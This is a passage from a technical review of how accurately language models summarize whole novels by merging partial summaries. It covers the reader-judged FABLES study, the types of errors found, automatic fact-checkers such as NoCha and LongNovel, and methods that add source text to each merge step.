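| Model | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.005 | −0.026 |
| Mistral | −0.014 | −0.040 |

The larger losses cannot have continued at that rate for all 100 rounds, because the score would have fallen below zero. The damage can come early. Chains that mixed several languages and models, with three to five translations per round, scored between 0.054 and 0.075 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred.

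Translation is very different from merging, so Mohamed and colleagues' rephrasing test is more relevant. They had models rephrase 30 news texts in English 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly drifted from the original. Accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round. It fell least when Llama was used alone and most in a chain that mixed three models.

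Rephrasing and merging both work from the previous output and never return to the original, but none of these figures can be used as a value for q. A typical book goes through about three merges, so only the first few rounds of these experiments are comparable. A merge also draws on several summaries, one of which may contradict an error in another, whereas a rephrasing chain has only one text and nothing to correct it with. But a merge has to shorten its input by a factor of five to ten and connect events that were far apart, while a rephraser can keep every claim. The models were also small even for 2025, and larger ones may well do better.

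The experiments resemble a running summary more closely, since a model may revise the same text some ninety times over a novel. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything reduced the damage in the translation chains, and so did lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's accuracy when translating through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. A running summary is unlikely to level off like that, because every revision has to make room for a new passage.

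## How faithful summaries of novels are, according to readers

People who know a book can count the false claims in its final summary. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) had readers do this for 26 books and five models. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results are a historical baseline, but those results remain the most detailed evidence on how faithful recursive summaries of whole novels are.

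### Readers who had already finished the book

To avoid paying people to read whole novels, Kim and colleagues used a freelancing site to hire 14 people who had recently read new books for pleasure. They bought 26 books that these readers listed. Most are novels from 2023 or early 2024, including many romances, fantasies and thrillers. One is nonfiction, and two came out before 2023. The books average about 121,000 tokens.

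Each model summarized every book by hierarchical merging, joining neighbouring summaries two at a time. GPT-4 then split the final summaries into about 24 claims each and replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own. One reader judged all five summaries of a book and could search its text. The work took about 11 hours per book and paid $200. The reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons. In total, the readers judged 3,158 claims.

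### Why famous books are poor tests

Since models can retell famous plots from memory, a good summary of *Pride and Prejudice* is weak evidence that a model can read or merge summaries well. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity to measure how familiar the novel's first chapter was to a small version of Llama 2. Perplexity is 1 if a model predicts every next token perfectly, and it rises as the predictions get worse. The chapter scored 1.3, while unpublished short stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6.

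In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine recent models summarize 150 public-domain novels, given either the full text or only the title and author. They compared the wording with Wikipedia's plot summaries using BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100. Summaries from the full text averaged 4.19, and those from the title and author averaged 3.62. As a baseline, Wikipedia's summaries of different novels scored 1.23 against one another. Models given only the title and author still achieved about four-fifths of the full-text summaries' overlap above that baseline. All these scores are low, and BLEU does not measure accuracy.

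A model's familiarity with a novel can hide errors that recursive summarization might cause. A model that has memorized the plot of *Pride and Prejudice* could correct an error about who is engaged to whom when it merges summaries, even if nothing in those summaries revealed the error. It could not rely on memory in this way with an unknown novel or a file of court papers.

### What the readers found

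| Model | Passage size, in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

A typical summary by Claude had about two claims that were not fully faithful, compared with eight or nine in a typical summary by Mixtral. Claude's figures cover only 24 of the 26 books because it declined to produce a final summary for the other two.

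Almost every summary contained at least one unfaithful claim. Kim and colleagues report five wholly faithful summaries out of 130 in one place and four in another. Of the four, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two, GPT-4 Turbo one and Mixtral one. If errors were scattered at random, Claude would have produced two or three wholly faithful summaries and GPT-3.5 Turbo almost none. One possible reason for the difference is that vague claims are hard to get wrong. Readers complained of vague or generic statements in 38.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries and in none of Claude's.

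For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3%. They disagreed on the remaining 9% or so, which is roughly the share of Claude's claims that were not fully faithful. This disagreement makes Claude's exact score uncertain, but it is too small to account for Claude's lead.

Readers who agree can also miss the same errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) covers 96 summaries of amateur stories, most of them under a page long. Three readers checked every sentence, agreed almost perfectly, and judged 63.5% of the summaries faithful. The share fell to 37.5% when the researchers also counted errors they had found themselves and errors that GPT-4 had suggested and they had confirmed. Most books in *FABLES* had only one reader, so the true error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

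### The kinds of false claim

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, sometimes giving one claim several labels.

| Subject of the claim | Share | Example from a summary | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father presses him to join the family business | The father bribes people to get Roman his dream job |
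| Event | 31.5% | Athena's mother confronts June about a stolen manuscript | She never confronts June |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | A man becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused his former girlfriend |
| The narrative as a whole | 11.2% | The story is non-linear and switches between worlds | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Juniper feels admiration for Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

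About half of the false claims (50.2%) took indirect reasoning to refute. One summary of Emma Cline's *The Guest* said that two characters, Alex and Jack, "bond over their shared experiences". The reader objected that they have none, since Jack comes from a wealthy home and what little the novel reveals of Alex's past suggests a very different life. No single sentence in the novel refutes the claim, and if the mistake began in a passage where the two get on well, someone checking only that passage might have accepted it.

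Another 36.8% directly contradicted the text. For instance, one summary placed a gathering at Victor's house instead of Helen's. The rest depended on a reader's judgment or on information from outside the book. A summary of Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* called it the first book in its series, but the reader knew from elsewhere that it is the second.

Only 7.2% of the objections to false claims were subjective, so differences of interpretation can't explain most of the errors.

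One of the published summaries shows how a recursive summary might keep a false impression that later pages correct. *Divine Rivals*, by Rebecca Ross, is a fantasy about two reporters, Iris and Roman, in a war between gods. Mixtral's summary refers to Iris's "late brother" and later says she is searching for him. In the novel he is alive and she finds him, as the other four models' summaries report. An early passage may have suggested that he was dead, or a merge may have turned a missing soldier into a dead one. The final summary is consistent with either explanation.

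### Omissions and events out of order

After judging the claims, readers commented on each summary as a whole. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each fault, based on these comments. Kim and colleagues themselves identified the effects of front and back matter.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important omissions | 52.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 65.4 |
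| Events out of order | 33.3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Influence of front or back matter | 0.0 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 34.6 |

Readers commented in their own words, so the summaries may have had faults they didn't mention. Key events were the most common omission, missing from between a third and two-thirds of each model's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out an important character in 23.1% of their summaries.

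An omission can mislead even when every remaining claim is faithful. In GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Iris falls in love with Roman and writes letters to "Carver, a mysterious figure". The summary never mentions that Roman is Carver, so someone relying on it would think they were two men. A reader who criticized a summary for leaving out Carver's identity called it "a huge plot point".

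The two models with the largest passages also tended to give too much space to the end of the book, in 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and at least 20% of Claude's. Hicke and colleagues matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described and found the same tendency in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models had the whole novel in one prompt, so merging can't be the cause. OpenAI's 2021 recursive system instead favoured earlier material.

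### How much merging contributed

The five models differed greatly in how much merging they did. An average book was split into about 60 passages of 2,048 tokens, which takes six rounds of merging in pairs. With passages of 100,000 tokens, most books were split into two. Claude's passages were long enough to hold nearly every book whole, so its score mostly reflects summarizing in one pass.

GPT-4 did dozens of merges per book and GPT-4 Turbo usually did one, yet their shares of faithful claims were almost identical, at 78.2% and 77.6%. This is some evidence against the idea that merging ruins a summary. But they are different models, and the difficulty of reading very long passages may have offset any benefit GPT-4 Turbo got from merging less. Claude's high score doesn't show that avoiding merges helps either, because the choice of model also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and GPT-4 all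 used the same passage size and still differed by up to nine percentage points. A fair test would give one model the same books with several passage sizes and have readers judge the results. Kim and colleagues did not do this, and they did not trace errors to the level where they arose.

GPT-4's score also doesn't show which steps introduced the errors. Suppose that merges keep true and false claims at the same rate, and that each of the seven steps (the passage summary and six merges) introduces errors into the same share of the claims that are still faithful. That share would need to be only 3.5% to leave 22% of the final claims less than fully faithful. A checker reading a 20-claim summary from one step would then find less than one new error on average. The final figure would be the same if 22% of the claims in the passage summaries were already wrong and the merges added no errors.

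The clearest clues about merging come from text outside the story, such as acknowledgements and author biographies. Kim and colleagues left this front and back matter in the books, and the program sometimes split off a small piece of it as the final passage. For *The Guest*, Claude described the novel in its first summary, but in its second it wrote that the excerpt was only a table of contents or similar material. Asked to merge them, Claude replied that the two did not seem to belong to the same story. It also declined to merge the summaries of Tessa Bailey's *Same Time Next Year*. The researchers thought this was better than inventing a connection, though it left both books without a usable summary.

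GPT-4 Turbo invented a storyline in its summary of Carissa Broadbent's *Six Scorched Roses*. The book is a fantasy romance about Lilith and Vale, and it ends with a mention of the author's social media accounts. In the summary, their story runs parallel to the lives of four modern city-dwellers who aren't in the book: an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator, a political activist on Twitter and a Facebook user called Taylor.

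At about 54,000 tokens, the novel fits easily into one of GPT-4 Turbo's passages, so the social media details were probably left over as a separate passage, as the back matter was for Claude. If so, the model made up a story to fit them, then merged the two stories as instructed. A section-level check would have caught the invention at the bottom of the tree, because the passage contained no story. If that check had missed it, the merge would have passed its own check, because one of the input summaries did describe an influencer called Alex.

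### Errors without long books

Short stories help separate misreading from the effects of length and merging. In one story from *STORYSUMM*, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports that "Her heart was mine". He then kills her and carves it out. According to the summary, the story is about someone who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The summary kept the romantic meaning even though the model had the entire story, which takes a few minutes to read. The three readers who checked the summary sentence by sentence also missed the error. A model or checker with access to the later pages can correct a false impression, but may not.

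Summary length may explain much of the gap between the two collections. In *STORYSUMM*, 37.5% of summaries were wholly faithful in the end, compared with 3% or 4% in *FABLES*. But the summaries of novels were about three times as long, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent, tripling the length would reduce 37.5% to about 5%. The comparison is rough because the models were different and the summaries of short stories were checked more strictly. Still, it suggests that faultless summaries of novels could be rare even if long books and merging caused no extra errors.

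*Reading Subtext* tests the effect of length more directly. Nine writers rated summaries of their own unpublished stories, which ran to almost 10,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 read each story whole, and the ratings of their summaries did not fall as the stories got longer. Llama 2 had to summarize the longer stories in parts and merge the results. The ratings of its summaries tended to fall with length, though the trend was not quite statistically significant. All these ratings combined faithfulness with coverage, coherence and analysis.

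The writers also marked individual errors. Llama sometimes treated two characters as one or split one into two, and the researchers think this happened because it lost track of characters between parts. Errors about who a character was made up 15 of Llama's 62 faithfulness errors, compared with 3 of 42 for the other two models together. Llama was a weaker model and made more mistakes overall, but its larger share of these errors is what one would expect if merging summaries causes confusion over names.

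### Later studies

Deng and colleagues (2025) also classified the errors in the models' answers about novels. Of these errors, 95% were unsupported additions, which the text neither stated nor reasonably implied. The other 5% misrepresented something in the text, usually a relationship or the identity of a person or thing.

This seems to conflict with *FABLES*, where readers judged only 19.4% of the false claims they classified to be unsupported and the rest to be contradicted by the book. Much of the difference probably arises because GPT-4o, rather than a reader, judged the answers. It was given only one excerpt at a time, so it could count true details from other chapters as additions. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models invent things.

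The same study found that, on average, the answers included about 86% of an excerpt's main points, half of the supporting points and a fifth of the fine details. Details from the middle of a book were the most likely to be missing. These models worked in a single pass, without merging, and still lost most of the details that might matter later.

More recent models still have trouble with faithfulness. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries written by humans and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, the raters ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time. They scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. A reader who judges summaries by their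 coherence would therefore tend to trust the less faithful one.

These ratings combine five collections of texts, only one of which, CNNSum, consists of novels. They also compare summaries with one another, so they don't measure what share of a model's claims about a novel is false. *LongNovel*, published in August 2026, compares itself with five earlier collections for testing models on novels, of which only *FABLES* has human judgments of summary errors for books of 100,000 tokens. After *FABLES*, Ou and Lapata audited recursive summaries, but of only one book.

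Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 study with models from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need new books as well as new summaries, because current models may have learned the plots of the original 26 from reviews and fan sites.

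## How well automatic checkers find errors in summaries of novels

The readers' judgments in *FABLES* cost Kim and colleagues about $40 per summary, which is too expensive to repeat after every change to a summarizer. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as checkers. The checkers below all compare a summary with the novel itself, not with lower-level summaries, but they differ in how much of the novel the model gets at once.

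| Design | What the model receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One claim and a few passages that a search program picks | The search misses the passage that settles the question |
| Whole book | A claim or a full summary, with the entire text | The model overlooks or misreads the passage |
| Matched windows | One piece of the summary and the part of the text that resembles it most | The program picks the wrong part, or a false alarm about one piece sinks a correct summary |

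A common search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. For the claim "Clara sells the house to her brother", it would find pages that mention Clara, the house and her brother, but it could easily miss a later page where a solicitor names the real buyer.

### Claims that readers had already judged

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested checkers on 723 claims from summaries of seven of the books in their study, each shorter than 125,000 tokens. They left out claims that were partly supported or impossible to verify. Readers had marked 654 of the 723 claims faithful and 69 false. A model labeled each claim true or false from the evidence it received.

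A checker that passed every claim would agree with the readers 90% of the time without finding a single error. Kim and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are false) with recall (the share of false claims that the checker flags):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A checker that flags 69 claims, 40 of them correctly, and has a precision and a recall of 58% has an F1 of 0.58. Flagging every claim would give an F1 of 0.17.

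| Evidence | Model | F1 for false claims | False claims caught, of 69 | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 | 55 | 534 |
| Quotations that readers chose | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 57 | 315 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 41 | 219 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 28 | 48 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 41 | 31 |

The F1 scores are from Kim and colleagues. The counts are calculated from those scores and the matching scores for faithful claims, and may be off by one or two.

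GPT-4 Turbo given five passages caught as many errors as Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, but it raised about seven times as many false alarms. The task was to judge whether each claim was true based on the text provided, so a model could reasonably label a true claim false if the passages didn't support it. Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

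Even the readers' own quotations often didn't provide enough evidence. In a sample of false claims, they fully covered the reader's objection only 56% of the time. One reader said a broad claim could have needed 20 or 30 quotations. Another thought the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

Claude 3 Opus was the best checker, but Kim and colleagues still considered it too unreliable to replace human readers. Of its mistakes, 23.1% concerned information outside the story, 20.5% involved points that required common sense, and 12.8% came from confusing characters.

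### Pairs of true and false claims

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test made of claims mostly written by people. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024, produced 1,001 pairs of claims, each with a true and a false version of the same point. In one pair, about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens. She cannot, because the object is really a cure for a poison. A checker that reads "key" literally could get this wrong.

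A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and calling every claim true scores 0%. Karpinska and colleagues had new readers judge 152 of the claims, and the readers gave the expected answer for 148 (97.4%).

The best model in the original test was GPT-4o, with 55.8%. For pairs that most of the leading models attempted, its score depended heavily on how much text it received:

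| Evidence for GPT-4o | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 retrieved excerpts | 28.9% |
| 25 retrieved excerpts | 46.5% |
| 50 retrieved excerpts | 51.0% |
| Whole book | 58.2% |

The excerpts averaged 285 words, so even five of them contained more text than an average passage in OpenAI's 2021 system. Yet GPT-4o with five excerpts did little better than chance. In a sample of 121 pairs, readers thought 47.9% required reasoning about the whole book and only 12.4% could be settled from one or two sentences. On average, the leading models judged 41.6% of the whole-book pairs and 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs correctly. They also often gave inaccurate explanations for correct verdicts, so their explanations need to be verified as well.

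*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score by early 2025, judging both claims correctly in 67.4% of pairs. Because it may have judged one claim correctly in some of the other pairs, its accuracy on individual claims was between 67% and 84%. The model is now over two years old, and current ones may do much better.

### LongNovel

*LongNovel* tests more recent models on judging whole summaries. It uses 29 Chinese novels and English chapters from BookSum, an older collection of literary summaries. People had summarized every chapter or section. For the Chinese novels, one annotator drafted each summary and two others revised it. The researchers then joined consecutive chapters into passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens.

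Gemini 3 Pro made most of the correct summaries by condensing the human summaries of each stretch to between 900 and 1,500 words. An automatic check compared the result with a human-written reference and sent weak summaries back for a second attempt. GPT-4o and two smaller models also wrote ordinary summaries, which other models sorted into correct and faulty. Models made the remaining faulty summaries by inserting errors into human summaries.

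The errors fall into eight types. The examples about Clara are invented.

| Type | What the summary gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person, place or organization, or who did what to whom | In *Sense and Sensibility*, Elinor grows attached to Robert Ferrars (it is Edward) |
| Number | A quantity, age or sum | An examination hall holds over 26,000 candidates (the text has 20,600) |
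| Relation | How people are related or connected | Clara's brother becomes her husband |
| Logical inversion | The meaning, which becomes the opposite | Fanny persuades John to provide generously for his sisters (she talks him out of it) |
| Event | What happened | Tess wakes the sleepwalking Angel Clare (she takes care not to) |
| Time | The order of events | Clara sells the house before the fire (she sells it afterwards) |
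| Cause | Why something happened | Clara sells because of the fire (she needs to pay a debt) |
| Fabrication | An action or thought with no basis in the text | Clara writes to her mother (she never does) |

The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty, with 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Models score each summary from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a pass. The labels follow the same scale, so a "correct" summary may still contain a small error.

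The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct summaries the model passes and the share of faulty ones it rejects. A model that passes every summary scores 0.50, as does one that rejects every summary.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
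| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on LongNovel | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

The researchers conclude that checking gets worse as texts get longer, and it did for most of these models, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longer texts. At 100,000 tokens, it passed 84% of the correct summaries and rejected 82% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-v3 passed 98% of the correct summaries but rejected only 36% of the faulty ones, so its passes were weak evidence that a summary was correct.

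Placing the summary before the novel's text instead of after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 64,000 tokens from 0.68 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

Errors in the order of events and in causes were the hardest to find. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.8% of number errors but only 36.3% of time errors. This is a concern for recursive summaries, because merging summaries requires connecting events from distant parts of a book.

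In one case, a DeepSeek model missed a false claim made up entirely of details from the text. In a Chinese historical novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellious prince, while a separate army of 70,000 goes to what is now Vietnam. The summary says the emperor sent 70,000 troops against the prince, and the model gave it 5 out of 5.

Strict checkers rejected some correct summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected one partly because the summary described a man as someone's eldest brother, which the model marked as ambiguous and classed as a number error.

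### How far to trust the scores

The scores are imprecise because there are only 100 summaries at each of the longer lengths. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat and 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true uncertainty may be greater, since many summaries cover the same novels, sometimes with overlapping chapters, and novels can differ widely in difficulty. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) tested a small model on questions about thirty novels. Its accuracy ranged from 0% on some to 100% on others, while switching between several search methods changed its overall accuracy by only two to four percentage points.

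About half of the faulty summaries in LongNovel's test set contain errors that a model inserted on request, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. Pham and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they trained a small Llama model on claims that other models had written from chapter outlines. Its score on similar claims about new books rose from 27.9% to 76.0%, but its score on NoCha, where people wrote the claims, rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. Pham and colleagues suggest that people write claims about details that outlines often leave out. Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, also found modest and uneven gains from training on model-written claims, though they used reports, meetings and other documents as well as stories.

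Qwen3-8B may therefore have improved after training partly because it learned to recognize the way models insert errors. At 64,000 tokens, its score rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with the full training set, but only to 0.61 when the researchers left out the inserted errors.

Gemini made about 70% of the test set's summaries labelled correct by condensing human summaries, and the automatic check compared its versions with human summaries rather than the novels. If a chapter summary recorded a character's lie as fact, the lie could have ended up in a summary labelled correct. Two people compared 204 of the test summaries with the source text, which should have removed some such errors.

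### When every piece has to pass

LongNovel also directly tests checking a summary piece by piece. A program divides the novel into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, without splitting sentences. For each piece, it looks for a block with similar meaning, moving only forwards through the story, and the model checks the piece against a wide window of text around that block. If the piece fails, the model checks it again against the whole novel. The summary passes only if every piece does.

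The researchers ran this test with two models at the two longer lengths. Each cell below is based on 50 summaries.

| Model and length | Method | Correct summaries passed | Faulty summaries rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, 64,000 tokens | Whole | 98% | 38% | 0.68 |
| | Pieces | 16% | 86% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-v3, 100,000 tokens | Whole | 98% | 36% | 0.67 |
| | Pieces | 8% | 92% | 0.50 |
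| GPT-5.2-chat, 64,000 tokens | Whole | 82% | 80% | 0.81 |
| | Pieces | 80% | 86% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, 100,000 tokens | Whole | 70% | 78% | 0.74 |
| | Pieces | 68% | 82% | 0.75 |

Checking by pieces made DeepSeek-v3 unable to tell faulty summaries from correct ones. At 100,000 tokens, it rejected 92% of each. GPT-5.2-chat was only slightly more accurate with pieces. At 64,000 tokens, it caught three more faulty summaries but wrongly rejected one more correct one.

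The requirement that every piece pass explains much of this. Let a be the chance that a checker wrongly rejects a correct piece, and n the number of pieces. If its mistakes are independent:

```
chance of rejecting a correct summary = 1 − (1 − a)^n
```

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct pieces, a correct summary checked in 20 pieces has a 36% chance of passing every check (0.95^20). The checker therefore rejects 64% of correct summaries. The last column of the next table uses 224 pieces, the approximate number of section-level checks for an average book in OpenAI's 2021 system.

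| False-alarm rate per piece | Correct summaries rejected, 20 pieces | Correct trees rejected, 224 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 18% | 89% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for an older model. In the 2024 test, Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged about 31 of 654 faithful claims, or 4.7%, even when given the whole book. If LongNovel's summaries had 20 pieces each, the results at 64,000 tokens would imply a false-alarm rate per piece of about 9% for DeepSeek-v3 and 1% for GPT-5.2-chat, a difference large enough to determine whether the method works.

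Rejecting a summary whenever any piece is flagged makes a weak checker seem better at finding errors than it is. Suppose one of a summary's 20 pieces is false and the checker can't detect the error. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the 19 true pieces, it will still reject the summary 62% of the time. Anyone testing such a checker needs to report how many correct summaries it rejects, or look at which pieces it flags.

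The best piece size also depended on the model. DeepSeek-v3 kept improving as the pieces grew from 50 to 150 characters, since larger pieces meant fewer chances for a false alarm. GPT-5.2-chat did best with pieces of 75 characters at 64,000 tokens and 100 characters at 100,000 tokens. The researchers think that larger pieces combined too many claims for GPT-5.2-chat to examine each one closely.

For a weak model, a single verdict on the whole summary is better than checking each piece and rejecting the summary if any piece fails, though the single verdict will miss many errors. A strong model can check piece by piece with little loss of accuracy, and its verdicts show where the suspected error is. A person could also review the flagged pieces instead of rejecting the whole summary. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct pieces, a correct summary of 20 pieces would have only one false flag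 on average.

These results don't show how well a checker would do if it saw only a few pages. LongNovel's windows were so wide that the model received more than half of the text on average, about 37,000 of 64,000 tokens and 59,000 of 100,000. The model also received the whole text before it could reject a piece, but a piece that passed on the first attempt got no second check, so an error that looked right within its window could still get through.

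### Newer models still need the right pages

Work on answering questions about fiction suggests that the best models now read well once they have the right text. *Narrative World Model* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 176 questions with different evidence:

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from a plain search | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Passages from a search using a graph of the story | 89.8% | 84.1% |
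| The chapters with the answer | 100% | 99.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had also helped settle the reference answers, which may have raised its score, but Gemini's results are close. Answering a question is easier in one respect than checking a summary, because someone has already decided which point matters. Still, the low scores with plain search suggest that a better model will not make up for giving the checker the wrong passages.

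Guiding the search with a summary of the whole text can improve it. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), a system that did this outscored a plain one of the same size by about 16% across five tests on long texts. But the guide could make the search worse if it is the summary being checked. A summary of "Silver Blaze" that wrongly calls Straker's death a murder might lead the search to the police investigation and away from the page where Holmes explains that the horse kicked him.

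## Ways to keep errors out of the final summary

Checkers miss many of the errors in finished summaries, so researchers have also tried changing how models write the summaries. Most of these changes give the model more of the original text at some step, or better guidance on what to look for in it.

| Change to the procedure | Errors it could prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add source text to each merge | Misreadings and new errors in merging | The program leaves out the sentence that settles the matter |
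| Ask a question at every step | Omission of the answer | Nobody thinks of the right question |
| Let a step look up other chapters | Misread pronouns, flashbacks and late revelations | The model has no reason to look |
| Have other models question the draft | Anything that a careful reader of the source would notice | The reviewers misread the text in the same way as the writer |
| Read the whole book at once | Errors due to missing context | The model overlooks or misreads part of the text |

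### Adding source text to the merge

Ou and Lapata split each document into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had the model summarize each chunk. Their program also selected some source text from the chunk, about as long as the summary. They compared three ways of selecting it:

- Extraction: a small model trained for the purpose picks up to 20 important sentences.
- Retrieval: BM25 looks for passages of about 100 tokens that share words with the summary.
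- Citation: the summarizing model cites numbered passages as it writes, and the program keeps the ones it cites most.

In the next merge, the selected text either replaced the summaries or accompanied them. When the model received both, it was instructed to take the gist from the summaries and use the source text "for proofreading only".

At each higher level, the program chose only from the text it had kept at the level below, so it could not recover a sentence it had dropped earlier. In "Silver Blaze", this method could correct the claim of murder only if the program kept Holmes's explanation until merging it with the opening pages.

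The test covered 151 sets of court records and 194 novels, all of at least 100,000 tokens, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models also summarized each document in one pass, after the program had cut off whatever did not fit in the context window. These are the main scores for the novels:

| What each merge receives | AlignScore, 8B | PRISMA, 8B | AlignScore, 70B | PRISMA, 70B |
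|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging (one pass, cut to fit) | 60.7 | 33.2 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Summaries (plain merging) | 55.8 | 37.8 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 59.1 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 57.2 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 56.4 | 38.4 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 55.1 | 34.6 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Extracted sentences only | 61.1 | 22.3 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
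| Retrieved passages only | 70.2 | 23.3 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cited passages only | 71.8 | 20.3 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

With the 8B model, plain merging scored lower than one pass on AlignScore and higher on PRISMA. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports a summary, and processes a long source in chunks. PRISMA compares the summary with one written by an expert. GPT-4o-mini splits both into facts and measures precision (the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports) and recall (the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary supports). PRISMA combines the two as F1 does.

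| Novels | Precision, 8B | Recall, 8B | Precision, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, cut to fit | 60.1 | 22.9 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| Plain merging | 61.5 | 27.3 | 59.4 | 32.7 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 56.0 | 30.1 | 57.2 | 37.9 |

With the 8B model, merging improved PRISMA mainly because the summaries covered more of what the experts considered important. The lower AlignScore is harder to interpret, because a sentence that combines events from several chapters may not match any one chunk well, even if it is true. SummaC, another measure that uses the source, hardly changed (38.8 for one pass and 38.7 for merging).

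Neither measure checks a claim against the whole source. AlignScore could rate "Someone murders Straker" as accurate because the opening of the story supports it. PRISMA would probably count that claim as an error, but it also counts a true detail as an error if the expert left it out.

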